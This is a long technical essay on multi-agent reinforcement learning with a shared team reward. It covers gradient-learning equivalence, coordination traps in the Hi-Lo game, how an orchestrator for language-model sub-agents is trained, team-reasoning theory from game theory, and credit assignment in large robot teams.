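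In the A/B game, for example, let p and q be the probabilities that members 1 and 2 choose B. Each member has one weight, u or v, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Suppose p is 0.4, q is 0.5, and both members choose B, which earns the team a reward of 10. The derivative of ln p with respect to u is 1 − p, or 0.6, and the derivative of ln q with respect to v is 1 − q, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, member 1 raises u by 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6, and member 2 raises v by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. A single learner that sets both weights would use the probability that both members choose B, which is pq. Since ln(pq) = ln p + ln q, the derivatives of ln(pq) with respect to u and v are also 0.6 and 0.5, so the single learner makes the same two changes.

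Neither member needs to know what the other did, but the updates are right only on average, so this doesn't fully solve the credit assignment problem. If each of a hundred warehouse robots completes an order half of the time, one robot's delivery changes the total by 1, while luck among the other 99 typically changes it by about 5. A single learner that adjusts all hundred policies by this method has the same difficulty, so noisy credit doesn't show that there are many optimizers.

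Designers can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, and the baseline can differ for each member. For example, if member 2 chose B, member 1 could subtract 10p = 4, its average reward against that choice. The average update stays the same as long as each member's baseline does not depend on its own action. Such individual signals are common. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classifies training methods for teams of language models, and in nine of the ten entries with a shared reward, the learning signal attaches to individual agents.

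### From equal updates to one optimizer

One could argue from the theorem that two members with a common reward are one optimizer, because they make the same updates as a single learner and the number of optimizers depends only on the updates.

This also assumes that the single learner is one optimizer, which equal updates cannot establish. Someone who is sure that the two members are two optimizers can use the same equality to conclude that the single learner was two all along. There is also no obvious limit to how finely a learner can be divided this way. Imagine one robot with a table of action probabilities that has a separate row for each observation. The probability of a history is again a product, and each factor contains parameters from only one row. By the same proof, a thousand rows that each follow their own gradient make the same updates as one robot. It would be odd to call this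 robot a thousand optimizers, so equal updates alone do not determine how many optimizers there are.

Other ways of counting are available, but they do not favour a single optimizer:

- Separate information. An update to member 1's weight uses member 1's actions and the reward, even if one program makes all the updates and has member 2's data in memory. This suggests two optimizers in both arrangements.
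- Separate parameters. Each arrangement has one set of parameters for member 1 and another for member 2, so this count is also two in both.
- Retraining one member alone. An engineer can freeze v and keep adjusting u, whether u belongs to an independent robot or is half of a larger program's parameters. Again, nothing distinguishes the arrangements.

Separate learners and a single learner differ in what happens if the reward stops being common. With separate learners, an engineer can change member 1's copy of the reward alone, as in the causal test. A single learner has only one number R, so the engineer would have to rewrite the program to get the same effect.

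This creates a problem for the argument's second premise. If "the updates" means only those that occur under the common reward, the premise leaves out a difference that an engineer can observe and use. If it also includes those that would occur under other rewards, the two arrangements no longer make the same updates. The difference still exists under a common reward, though it is hidden. The theorem does rule out the weaker claim that learning in separate members must pull the team in different directions. Under its conditions, training increases a single value, even though it works through parts that an engineer could separate.

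The theorem also describes only training and does not establish what the trained members pursue. Both arrangements end with the same parameters, so they produce the same robots with the same behaviour. The number of optimizers therefore cannot affect what those robots have learned to pursue. A member might respond to the reward itself or to something that merely accompanied it, and the proof is compatible with either.

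### Gradient learning in the A/B game

In the A/B game one can compute the gradient exactly. The average reward is

V = 10pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q)

Its slope in p is 15q − 5, and its slope in q is 15p − 5. Each member therefore moves towards B only if its partner chooses B more than a third of the time. B also spread in the randomly pairing population only when its frequency was above a third.

If both start below one third, both drift to A. If the algorithm adjusts the probabilities directly, adding 0.01 times the slope at each step, a pair that starts at p = q = 0.3 reaches A-A after 17 steps, and one that starts at p = q = 0.4 reaches B-B in the same number. When the members start at different probabilities and the steps are small, the pair ends at B-B if p + q starts above two thirds and at A-A if it starts below. A pair that starts at 0.1 and 0.5 therefore ends at A-A, although member 1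 moves towards B at first.

The pair's poor equilibrium does not show that there are several optimizers, because a single learner can reach it too. By the theorem, a single gradient learner with a factored policy gets stuck in the same way. So does a pair with parameter sharing, which has only one parameter and one learning process. If both members use the same p, the average reward is 10p² + 5(1 − p)² and its slope is 30p − 10, which is negative below one third. If p starts below one third, learning therefore moves it to zero, where the pair gets half of the possible reward.

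The trap comes from the factored form of the policy. From any starting point, a single controller with a separate probability for each joint action can move one percentage point of probability from A-A to B-B, which raises the average reward by 0.05. A factored pair at A-A cannot make this change, because if both members start to choose B 1% of the time, they play B-B only once in 10,000 rounds and mismatch in about 2% of rounds, so the average falls from 5 to about 4.90.

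### What a factored policy cannot represent

Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this limit with a meal. One part of the controller chooses between vodka and milk, and the other between pickles and cereal. In their example, the best diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90% of the time. A joint controller can follow it exactly. If the parts choose independently, one picking vodka 10% of the time and the other picking pickles 10% of the time, 81% of meals are milk with cereal, 1% are vodka with pickles, and the remaining 18% are the bad combinations, vodka with cereal or milk with pickles.

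No other choice of probabilities helps. The controller avoids serving vodka with cereal only if it never chooses vodka or always chooses pickles. It avoids serving milk with pickles only if it always chooses vodka or never chooses pickles. Only two factored policies satisfy both conditions: one serves milk with cereal every day, and the other serves vodka with pickles every day.

This is a real difference between a team of independent members and a single agent with a joint policy, but it lowers reward less often than one might expect. If every member can see the full state, some policy without randomness is optimal, and a factored controller can represent it. In the A/B game that policy is B-B. In the meal example, random choice helps only because variety is assumed to be good in itself. With partial observations, random choice can be useful, and independent members may then lose reward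 because they can't coordinate their choices. A signal that both can see, such as a public die roll, would let them choose the right pairs 10% and 90% of the time while each still followed its own policy.

The difference also concerns the form of the policy, not the number of learners. A single program can train a factored controller, and Peshkin and colleagues prove their theorem only for factored controllers. Anyone who compares a team with a single agent therefore has to specify whether that agent uses a joint or a factored controller. For two members with two options each, a joint controller needs three free probabilities and a factored one needs two. For a hundred members, the joint controller needs 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 and the factored one needs a hundred.

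### Equilibria and local optima

A-A is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no member can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Gradient learners tend to stop at local optima, where no small change to the parameters raises the value, even if all members change together. If Nash equilibria and local optima always coincided, it would make little difference whether one analysed a team's learning member by member or as a whole.

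Peshkin and colleagues argue that every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any change by one member alone lowers the value, is a local optimum for gradient learning. They note that the value falls when either member changes its own parameters, and infer that it falls in every direction. This doesn't follow, because the value can still rise when both members change together. Suppose the value near an equilibrium is V = 3xy − x² − y², where x and y are the distances that members 1 and 2 have moved away from it. If only one moves, V falls. If both move by the same amount x, V rises by x². The equilibrium is strict, but a gradient learner that starts slightly off it in this direction will move away.

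Their conclusion still holds at A-A, because small moves towards B lower the reward whether one member makes them or both do. Only a large joint change raises it. If both members choose B with the same probability, that probability must be above two thirds for them to do better than at A-A.

Peshkin and colleagues show that a gradient learner can stop at a local optimum that is not a Nash equilibrium, because one member could do better by making a large change to its own policy. For instance, a robot might have found the best version of its current route when a completely different route would be faster. A robot learning alone can get stuck in the same way.

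Their experiment with a safe branch (5) and a risky one (10 for a match, −10 for a mismatch) is more encouraging, but it involves a different kind of equilibrium. Let s be the probability that member 1 takes the risk, and let a and b be the probabilities with which the two members choose the first action once they are there. Leaving out discounting, the value is

V = 10s(2a − 1)(2b − 1) + 5(1 − s)

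If both members choose at random on the risky branch, a and b are one half and the slope in s is −5, which explains why the learners typically drifted towards safety at first. The slope in b is 20s(2a − 1), so when s is above zero and member 1 has even a slight preference on the risky branch, member 2 has an incentive to develop the same preference. This incentive never disappeared, because s stayed above zero in all ten runs.

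The same encoding does not help a pair at A-A. Even if it keeps p and q above zero, both slopes remain negative while p and q are below one third. In the branch game, a member can move towards coordination without lowering the expected reward while the pair mostly plays safe, but at A-A every step towards B lowers it. The ten successful runs are therefore weak evidence about games like A/B.

Peshkin and colleagues also tested separate gradient learners in simulated soccer on a 6-by-5 grid. Two learners play against one opponent with a fixed strategy and get +1 or −1 when the ball goes into a goal. Each can move, stay or pass. In the harder version, each player knows only what is in the four cells next to it and who has the ball.

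For comparison, a central value-based learner chose both players' actions. With a full view of the field, it seemed to find the best joint policy. With only the two players' limited views, it was erratic, settling sometimes on good policies and sometimes on bad ones. The separate gradient learners did considerably better with the same limited views. But the central learner used a different algorithm and a different kind of policy, so this result does not show that two optimizers are better than one. By the theorem, a central gradient learner with the same factored policy would have done exactly as well as the separate learners.

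Without the option to pass, the players did much worse against an opponent that chased the ball and against one that guarded its goal, but passing made no difference against an opponent that moved at random. Peshkin and colleagues conclude that the players had learned to cooperate in some sense. A single program could have learned the same passes, so this kind of cooperation is not evidence for one optimizer or for several. In informal tests with one defender and more than two ball-chasers, the learners mostly ran to their own goal and stayed there.

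### Where the equivalence breaks down

The theorem applies only if members follow the gradient of the common reward and update simultaneously, but many practical methods meet neither condition.

Value-based learning is the clearest exception, because the right estimate of an action's value depends on what the member's partner currently does. Peshkin and colleagues mention a 1998 study of agents that each learn in this way. In it, Claus and Boutilier looked at how the game's structure and the way agents explore affect whether they settle on an equilibrium.

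Suppose both members of an A/B pair estimate B at 4, and they play B-B and earn 10. With a step size of 0.1, each raises its estimate to 4.6. Suppose instead that a single learner predicts the reward of a joint action by adding two numbers, one for each member's choice, and that both numbers are 4. Its prediction of 8 is 2 too low, so it raises each number to 4.2. Although the policies are factored and the reward is common, the updates differ because each member predicts the whole reward, while the single learner divides the prediction between them.

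Separate value learners can also interfere with each other. Suppose member 1 estimates B at 2 and A at 1.5, while member 2 estimates A at 2 and B at 1.5. They play B-A and earn nothing. After three rounds, each has reduced its estimate for its current action to about 1.46, so both switch at once to A-B. That also earns nothing, and one round later both switch back. They keep switching at the same time until one of them happens to explore, even though each switch would have been right if the partner had kept its action.

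A single value learner that keeps an estimate for each joint action escapes such problems, and escapes A-A as well. If it starts with estimates of 5 for A-A and 0 for B-B and occasionally tries B-B, its estimate for B-B exceeds 5 after seven tries. The separate learners may play B-B just as often, but each averages those successes with the many more rounds in which it chose B and its partner chose A.

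Even for gradient learners, where the pair ends up can depend on the order of the updates. This happens, for example, when p is 0.1, q is 0.5, and the algorithm adds 0.1 times the slope.

| Order of updates | After one round (p, q) | Where the pair ends |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.35, 0.15 | A-A |
| Member 1, then member 2 | 0.35, 0.525 | B-B |
| Member 2, then member 1 | 0, 0.15 | A-A |

If member 1 updates first, member 2 responds to a partner that chooses B 35% of the time, just above the threshold, and also moves towards B. If both update at once, member 2 responds to the old value of 10% and moves away from B. Peshkin and colleagues call simultaneous learning an important requirement and suggest that the arrival of the reward could synchronize the members. The order matters much less when the steps are very small.

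Many algorithms limit how far a single update can change a policy, since the slope reliably predicts the effect of only small changes. The permitted range is called a trust region. In a team, even if each member stays within its limit, their combined change can lower the reward. Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.4, which gives an average reward of 3.3, and each member may change its probability by at most 0.2. Member 1's slope is positive, and raising p to 0.5 alone would increase the reward to 3.5. Member 2's slope is negative, and lowering q to 0.2 alone would increase the reward to 3.4. If both members make these changes at once, the reward falls to 3.0.

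Each member stays within its limit and makes a change that would help on its own, but the two changes together lower the reward. This doesn't happen if member 2 waits for member 1 to update and then recalculates its slope. With p at 0.5, member 2's slope is positive, so it moves up to 0.6 and the reward rises to 4.0. A learner that treated the pair as one policy could limit the joint change directly. Separate members have to coordinate their updates, take turns, or use steps so small that their interaction hardly matters.

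These failures show that the number of learning processes can affect results, but we can't always infer that number from the failures. A single program would make the same mistakes if it updated its parameters in turns or applied separate limits to separate groups of them. An exact comparison requires knowing the algorithm as well as the reward.

### A team in which only one member learns

Optimizers should be easier to count if only one member of a team learns. The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes such a case. Kimi K2.5 is a language model from Moonshot AI that can use tools such as web search. In its "Agent Swarm" mode, an orchestrator divides a task into parts, creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel, and combines their results. In an example from Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a user asks for the top creators in 100 YouTube niches, and the system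 creates a search specialist for each niche.

Moonshot AI's launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. Zhang treats these figures as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced, but considers Kimi the clearest public example of a team of language models with a trained orchestrator. The swarm now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, but the training method described here is K2.5's.

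During this training, the sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier checkpoints. The algorithm treats their answers as observations from the environment and updates only the orchestrator. The Kimi Team says that training all the agents at once is unstable and that the final result is a poor guide to which agents did well. A sub-agent can make a mistake even when the final answer is correct, or do its part well when the answer is wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, because updates that are right on average can still be far too noisy to be practical.

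Only the orchestrator learns in this phase, so the optimizer is the orchestrator and not the whole swarm. It learns to use the sub-agents well, much as it learns to use a search engine. The designers replaced the sub-agents during training, starting with small models for efficiency and moving to larger ones later. Giving the sub-agents the same reward as the orchestrator would change nothing, because their policies are frozen.

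An A/B pair with one frozen member would usually do worse than a pair of learners. If member 2 always chooses A, member 1 learns A, and training never gets them to B-B. The swarm avoids this because its sub-agents follow instructions. If member 2 did whatever member 1 told it, member 1 could try "both choose B" as a single option and learn that its reward is 10. Training one member would then be enough to find the best joint action. Similarly, the orchestrator can change what the whole team does without changing the sub-agents' parameters, so it comes closer to comparing joint actions than either of two separate learners does.

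It can still get stuck. The Kimi Team calls one local optimum "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does all the work alone even though it could delegate. To prevent this, the designers used a reward with three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Alone, it would encourage the orchestrator to create many useless ones, so the middle part rewards it when sub-agents finish their assignments. The last part measures how well the swarm completed the task. The designers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually the reward depends only on the result. The extra rewards act on the orchestrator as a temporary bonus for choosing B would act on a pair at A-A.

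The designers also count time in a way that favors parallel work. At each stage, they add the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 steps lowers the count to 21, although the total work stays the same. Adding sub-agents without shortening the longest job doesn't lower the count. The Kimi Team reports that in tests of broad web search, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

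The swarm therefore behaves like a coordinated team, but in this phase its training contains only one optimizer, the orchestrator, which is itself a member of the team. This is a problem for inferring a team's goal from the number of optimizers that produced it, because the number would change if Moonshot AI trained the frozen sub-agents too, even if the task reward stayed the same. Limits on updates would also work differently. K2.5's algorithm ignores the parts of an update where the new policy has moved too far from the old one, which limits how much the swarm's policies can change at once when only the orchestrator is learning. If a hundred sub-agents were also learning, each could stay within its own limit while their combined changes made the result worse.

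## Whether identical payoffs are enough for team agency

The two robots stuck at A-A learned by trial and error and never saw the payoff table. Two people who could study the table would surely both choose B. Standard game theory cannot explain why they should, and some economists conclude that the explanation requires the pair itself to be an agent.

Game theorists call the A/B game a Hi-Lo game. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) defines Hi-Lo as a game in which two players choose from the same labels, and one label has a higher payoff than any other. Both players receive the same positive payoff if their labels match and nothing otherwise. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) gives an example from football. One player can pass left or right, a teammate has to run to the side the ball is passed to, and a shot from the left is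 more likely to score.

### Why individual reasoning does not select B

The argument for a team agent starts from two rational players who face the A/B table once and cannot communicate.

1. The payoffs are identical, and this is common knowledge: each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. It is also common knowledge that both are rational, meaning that each maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs.
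2. Each player asks, "What should I do, given what the other will do?"
3. The answer is B if the other chooses B with a probability above one third, and A if that probability is lower. Both A-A and B-B are therefore equilibria.
4. Player 1 has a reason to choose B only if it has a reason to expect B from player 2. But player 2 has a reason to choose B only if it has a reason to expect B from player 1.
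5. Rationality and identical payoffs therefore do not imply that either player should choose B.
6. Yet B is plainly the right choice, so the account of how rational players reason must be incomplete.

The last step relies on an intuition that nearly everyone shares. Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of experimental participants choose the high option, even when the labels are neutral.

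One way to break the circle is to assume that a player who has no idea what the other will do should treat both choices as equally likely, which makes B the better choice. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reply that the other player does not choose at random. If the reasoning were sound, the other player could follow it too and would certainly choose B, contradicting the assumed 50%. However, the assumption can be true of two untrained learners, because designers often start them with random choices.

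### Asking what "we" should do

The theory of team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed from the 1990s on, gives up the second premise. A player instead asks, "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions, and does its own part. Gold and Sugden write this out as an inference:

1. I belong to group S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S, that is, thinks of S as a single agent with a single objective.
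3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants to maximize U.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one combination of actions gives a higher U than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

In the A/B game, U is the common payoff and the best combination is B-B, so each player should choose B. If the group S has only one member, the same steps describe ordinary individual reasoning, so Gold and Sugden treat individual reasoning as a special case of team reasoning. Each player works out the joint plan alone, so the pair, unlike the court in List and Pettit's example, needs no procedure for forming a group judgement.

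Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how players come to identify with a group. For Bacharach, it depends on framing. A player sees the game as a problem "for us" or "for me" without choosing between them, much as one can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. A team reasoner must therefore allow for a partner with the other frame. Let ω be the probability that a player reasons as a team member, and suppose that all other players choose A. If team reasoners choose B, the pair's expected payoff is 10ω² + 5(1 − ω)², which exceeds the certain 5 from A-A only if ω is above two thirds. When ω is 0.6, the expected payoff is 4.4, so a team reasoner should choose A. But an individual reasoner who is 60% sure that the partner will choose B should also choose B, which has an expected payoff of 6, against 2 for A. The answers differ because the individual takes the partner's behaviour as given,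 while the team reasoner compares plans for both players.

Sugden holds that players should reason as a team only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. In later work he also accepts conventions that merely give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the A/B game, a player can guarantee an average of 3.33 by choosing B a third of the time, and A-A pays 5, so A-A also qualifies. Gold and Colman point out that this version of the theory no longer singles out the best outcome, so a pair that stays at A-A could still be a team in Sugden's later sense.

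None of this shows that a rational player must identify with its group. Gold and Colman think instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to given ends, cannot settle whether it must, because the ends have to be assigned to someone first. They add that the individual has no automatic priority. Economists sometimes model one person as a series of momentary selves with different preferences, but most people would not conclude that only the momentary self counts.

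### A change of payoffs and a change of agent

B is no easier to justify if the players care about each other. Suppose a player gives weight λ to its own payoff and 1 − λ to its partner's. Because the two payoffs are identical, every box keeps its original value whatever λ is. At B-B, for example, 10λ + 10(1 − λ) = 10. If each player cares about the sum of the payoffs, every number doubles, which gives no new reason to choose B.

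Gold and Sugden call this kind of adjustment a payoff transformation. Team reasoning also involves an agency transformation, a change in who is deciding. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 6 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets 0. Defecting is better for an individual whatever the other does. If both players instead receive the average of the two payoffs, the table becomes:

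| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8 | 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5 | 6 |

A designer makes the same change by replacing individual rewards with a common one. Neither player can then gain at the other's expense, but joint defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers the common reward from 6 to 5. The conflict of interest becomes a coordination problem much like Hi-Lo.

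In some games, a common reward solves the problem completely. Gold and Colman claim that giving both players' payoffs equal weight turns the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, into a Hi-Lo game, but this appears to be a mistake. The average payoff is 3 if both players cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if both defect, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Joint defection remains a stable outcome after averaging only if its total payoff is higher than the total when one player cooperates and the other defects.

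*Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning* uses "incompatibility claim" for the view that payoff transformations cannot explain coordination in common-interest games. The calculation with λ supports this claim only for adjustments that depend on the players' payoffs alone. A designer could instead pay both members of an A/B pair an extra 6 for each member that chooses B. Each member would then get 5 for A-A, 6 for a mismatch and 22 for B-B, so B would be better whatever the partner did. The members could then choose B without asking what "we" should do, but the designer would have had to answer that question first, by working out that B-B is best for the pair.

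A common reward without such a bonus changes only the payoffs. It does not make the members reason as a team, and in the A/B game it gives a member who reasons individually no reason to prefer B.

### Replies that keep the individual as the agent

In their 1988 theory of how players select among equilibria, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a "payoff-dominance principle" to individual rationality. If an equilibrium is better for everyone than any other outcome, the principle requires players to choose it. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten considered the principle a temporary workaround, and Harsanyi later abandoned it because of an argument by Robert Aumann.

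Aumann's argument is about a Stag Hunt and does not carry over to the A/B game. Two hunters who go after a stag get 9 each, and two who go after hares get 7 each. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player who plans to hunt hares still wants the other to hunt the stag, since this raises its own payoff from 7 to 8. Its promise to hunt the stag therefore carries no information. In the A/B game, a player who plans to choose A wants its partner to choose A too, so it has no reason to announce B. The objection that the principle assumes what it should explain still applies. Team reasoning also needs an extra assumption, common knowledge that both players identify with the pair, but it then derives B by ordinary maximization.

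Cognitive hierarchy theory proposes that people think only a few steps ahead. Level-0 players choose at random or by a simple habit, level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level 0 is random, every player from level 1 up chooses B. Gold and Colman accept that this may describe real behaviour but deny that it is rational in the standard sense, because a level-1 player assumes that its partner chooses at random, which is often false.

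Under the theory, whether players choose B also depends on how level-0 players choose. If level-0 players choose A 80% of the time, perhaps because it comes first in the alphabet, A is the best reply for level-1 players, and players at every higher level choose A as well.

A different reply applies to players who know they are copies of each other. If both run the same program on the same information, they will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then A-A and B-B, and B-B has the higher payoff. Gold and Colman class such arguments as evidential reasoning, in which a player treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Most decision theorists reject this reasoning because it confuses correlation with causation. They say that a player in a prisoner's dilemma still does better by defecting, whatever its copy does.

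That objection has less force in the A/B game, where the better choice depends on what the copy does. A copy that refuses to reason evidentially has no better argument for A. The argument from copies therefore seems to give individuals a reason to choose B, provided they know they are copies and accept evidential reasoning.

Evidential decision theory works less well when the best plan gives the players different tasks. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) object in *Team reasoning and collective rationality* that it fails to predict the compelling choice in simple games of this type. Suppose two identical robots earn 10 if the first picks orders and the second packs them, 5 if they swap jobs, and nothing if both do the same job. A robot that expects the other to choose the same job as it does will expect to earn nothing from either job. The robots could instead consider a common rule, such as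 "the first picks and the second packs", but they would then be comparing plans for the pair, much as team reasoners do.

Parameter sharing makes learners copies of one another, but this argument still doesn't apply to them. Gradient learning never compares A-A with B-B directly, as selection among clonal pairs does.

### Experiments on team reasoning

Team reasoning, cognitive hierarchy theory with a random level 0, and the argument from copies all predict that people will choose B in the A/B game, so evidence that they do cannot show which kind of reasoning they use. Colman and colleagues tested games in which the payoffs are not identical and the best outcome for the pair is not an equilibrium.

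In their first experiment, 81 people, mostly students, each chose one of five options in four everyday stories. Each option gave some money to the chooser and some to an unknown partner, and the researchers paid out one story selected at random. In a story about raising money for charity, option C gave the chooser £5 and the partner £6, while option D gave them £6 and £4. If both people chose C, each would receive £11, compared with £10 if both chose D, but each person would gain £1 by switching from C to D whatever the other chose.

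| Story | Chose C (best for the pair) | Chose D (best for the chooser) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a test site for genetically modified crops | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | 22% | 59% |

The framing seems to have mattered more than the size of the benefit. Two players who both chose C instead of D gained £2 each in the poker story and £1 each in the charity story, yet far fewer players chose C in the poker story. This fits Bacharach's idea that some situations prompt people to think as "we" more readily than others.

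A published comment, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, objects that the first experiment cannot distinguish team reasoning from a prosocial preference. In the charity story, C adds £11 to the pair's total and D adds £10, whatever the partner does. Anyone who wants a high total will choose C, so a change in how each player values the payoffs is enough to explain the result.

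The second experiment is harder to explain this way. The same 81 people played five abstract games with three options each. In every game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose E, but both earn more if both choose C. In game 1, for example, each player gets £8 if both choose C and £6 if both choose E, but a player who expects the other to choose C can get £9 by choosing D. The last column below, calculated from the payoffs, gives the best choice for someone who expects their partner to choose at random, as a level-1 player might.

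| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

A majority chose C in every game, although its lead over E was statistically significant only in games 1, 3 and 4. The comment suggests that some participants were team reasoners while others thought only a few steps ahead, and the table fits this well. In games 1, 2, 3 and 5, the second most popular option is a best reply to a random partner. In game 4, that best reply is C, and C has by far its highest share there.

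Between 76% and 88% of those who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. They could have earned £1 more by choosing differently, so they were not maximizing their own money. But they may have chosen C without team reasoning. Someone who wants a high total and already expects C should also choose C, and people may expect C because they assume others think as they do.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory more directly, using one-shot coordination games in which players can use a focal point, an option that stands out from the rest. One of its two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People probably use both, depending on the situation, so a pair's success in coordinating is only weak evidence that they reasoned as a team.

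### Learners that do not deliberate

Two simple value learners do not meet the argument's first two premises, because they do not know the payoff table and have no beliefs about each other's rationality. Rational players get stuck because each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to choose, but these learners form no such expectations. From a random start, they can learn B without either one reasoning about what "I" or "we" should do.

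Colman and colleagues describe two honeybee scouts as players in a Hi-Lo game. The scouts return to their swarm from different possible nesting sites and dance to indicate where the sites are and how good they are. They cannot discuss their intentions, yet they agree on the better site.

The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote definitions that help separate behaviour from reasoning. Team preference is a ranking of outcomes that the team's decisions reveal. Team-directed reasoning requires an individual to judge combinations of the members' actions by some objective. Two learners that always play B-B behave as if the pair preferred that outcome, but if each stores only one estimate for A and one for B, neither can judge combinations.

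Such a pair therefore lacks agency in choice, the kind the Hi-Lo argument is about, but it can still have a goal in other senses. The reward still measures the same thing, and a pair trained from scratch still responds when the designer changes the payoff table. Unlike the pair, a single controller compares all four joint actions. On Gold and Sugden's account, this is the special case of a team with one member, because only the controller makes decisions.

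Members that can reason from a description of a new game, as language models can, might reason as a team. The A/B game would be a poor test of this, because a member that expected a random partner would also choose B. A better test would add a third option, C. The team receives 8 if neither member chooses B, 10 if both do, and nothing if only one does. With a random partner, B averages 3.33 and A and C each average 5.33, so a level-1 player avoids B while a team reasoner chooses it. A member that assumed its partner was a copy of itself would also choose B, so the test would also need games in which the best plan gives the members different tasks. Even then, a member trained on many such games might only have learned to choose the action that goes with the largest number in the table.

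## What individual members learn from a team reward

A member that has learned to choose the action with the largest number in the table will usually earn its team a high reward, but it isn't pursuing a high reward. We can't infer this from bad teamwork alone, because members can fail their team for reasons unrelated to their goals.

### Why a robot might stand idle

Suppose one of the hundred warehouse robots stands still while orders wait, although all hundred receive the same reward for each completed order. There are at least three possible explanations:

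- Private cost. Driving drains the robot's battery, which the reward leaves out.
- Poor credit. The robot's own deliveries make so little difference to the total that it has not learned that they help.
- A different objective. During training, staying near the packing station happened to go along with high rewards, and the robot learned to stay there.

Economists call the effect of private costs free riding. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström studied workers who each bear the cost of their own effort and share their joint output. He proved that if they share all of the output and nobody can observe individual effort, no sharing rule makes it an equilibrium for everyone to put in the effort that is best for the group. For example, if a hundred workers share equally, an extra hour of work that produces 1 and costs the worker 0.3 earns that worker only 0.01.

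A common reward avoids this problem because the designer copies it instead of dividing it. Each robot receives the full 1, which is more than the 0.3 it loses in battery use. Holmström's similar remedy was to bring in an outsider who can pay out more or less than the team produces. Copying does not remove every conflict, though, because the robots' payoffs are no longer identical once battery use is subtracted. If one robot is enough to clear a blocked aisle, each would do better if another one went, since it would then get 1 instead of 0.7.

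Under a common reward, a member has a goal of its own only if it has learned an objective that differs from the reward. The learning algorithm responds only to the reward, so if the reward doesn't include battery use, draining the battery can't teach a robot to idle. A robot might still have learned to save its battery, and it would then have a separate goal. A robot that idles because the algorithm poorly estimates its contribution to the reward has no such goal, since better estimates would be enough to get it working.

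### Credit assignment in a large team

A simple case shows how much harder credit assignment gets as a team grows. Suppose the team reward is the number of orders that N robots complete in a round, and each robot independently completes one about half the time. One robot can choose between two routes, which give it a 60% and a 40% chance of completing its order, so the true difference in expected team reward is δ = 0.2.

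The variance of one robot's contribution, σ², is about 0.25. Variances of independent contributions add up, so the team reward has a variance of Nσ². If the robot takes each route m times and compares the average team rewards, the typical error of this comparison (its standard error) is √(2Nσ²/m). For δ to be twice as large as the error, the robot has to take each route

m = 8Nσ²/δ² = 50N

times. The number of tries grows in proportion to the size of the team.

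| | One robot alone | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error after 50 tries of each route | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the worse route looks better after 50 tries | 2% | 42% |
| Tries of each route needed | 50 | 5,000 |

All hundred robots can learn from the same rounds if they vary their routes independently, so the team needs about 10,000 rounds in total, not 10,000 for each robot. The reward can be either the sum or the average of the contributions, because dividing by the number of robots shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

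More careful statistics would not remove the problem. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that relies only on a global reward needs a number of samples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. With local rewards, some algorithms need a number that grows only logarithmically. If a team grows from 100 to 10,000 members, a linear requirement grows a hundredfold, while a logarithmic one doubles.

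The difficulty comes from variation in what the other members contribute, not from their number alone. If the other 99 robots always completed the same number of orders, one robot's result would show up in the total immediately. Members that are still exploring vary in what they contribute, so they make it harder for each other to learn.

### Rewards for one member's own effect

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one member had done something else:

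Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

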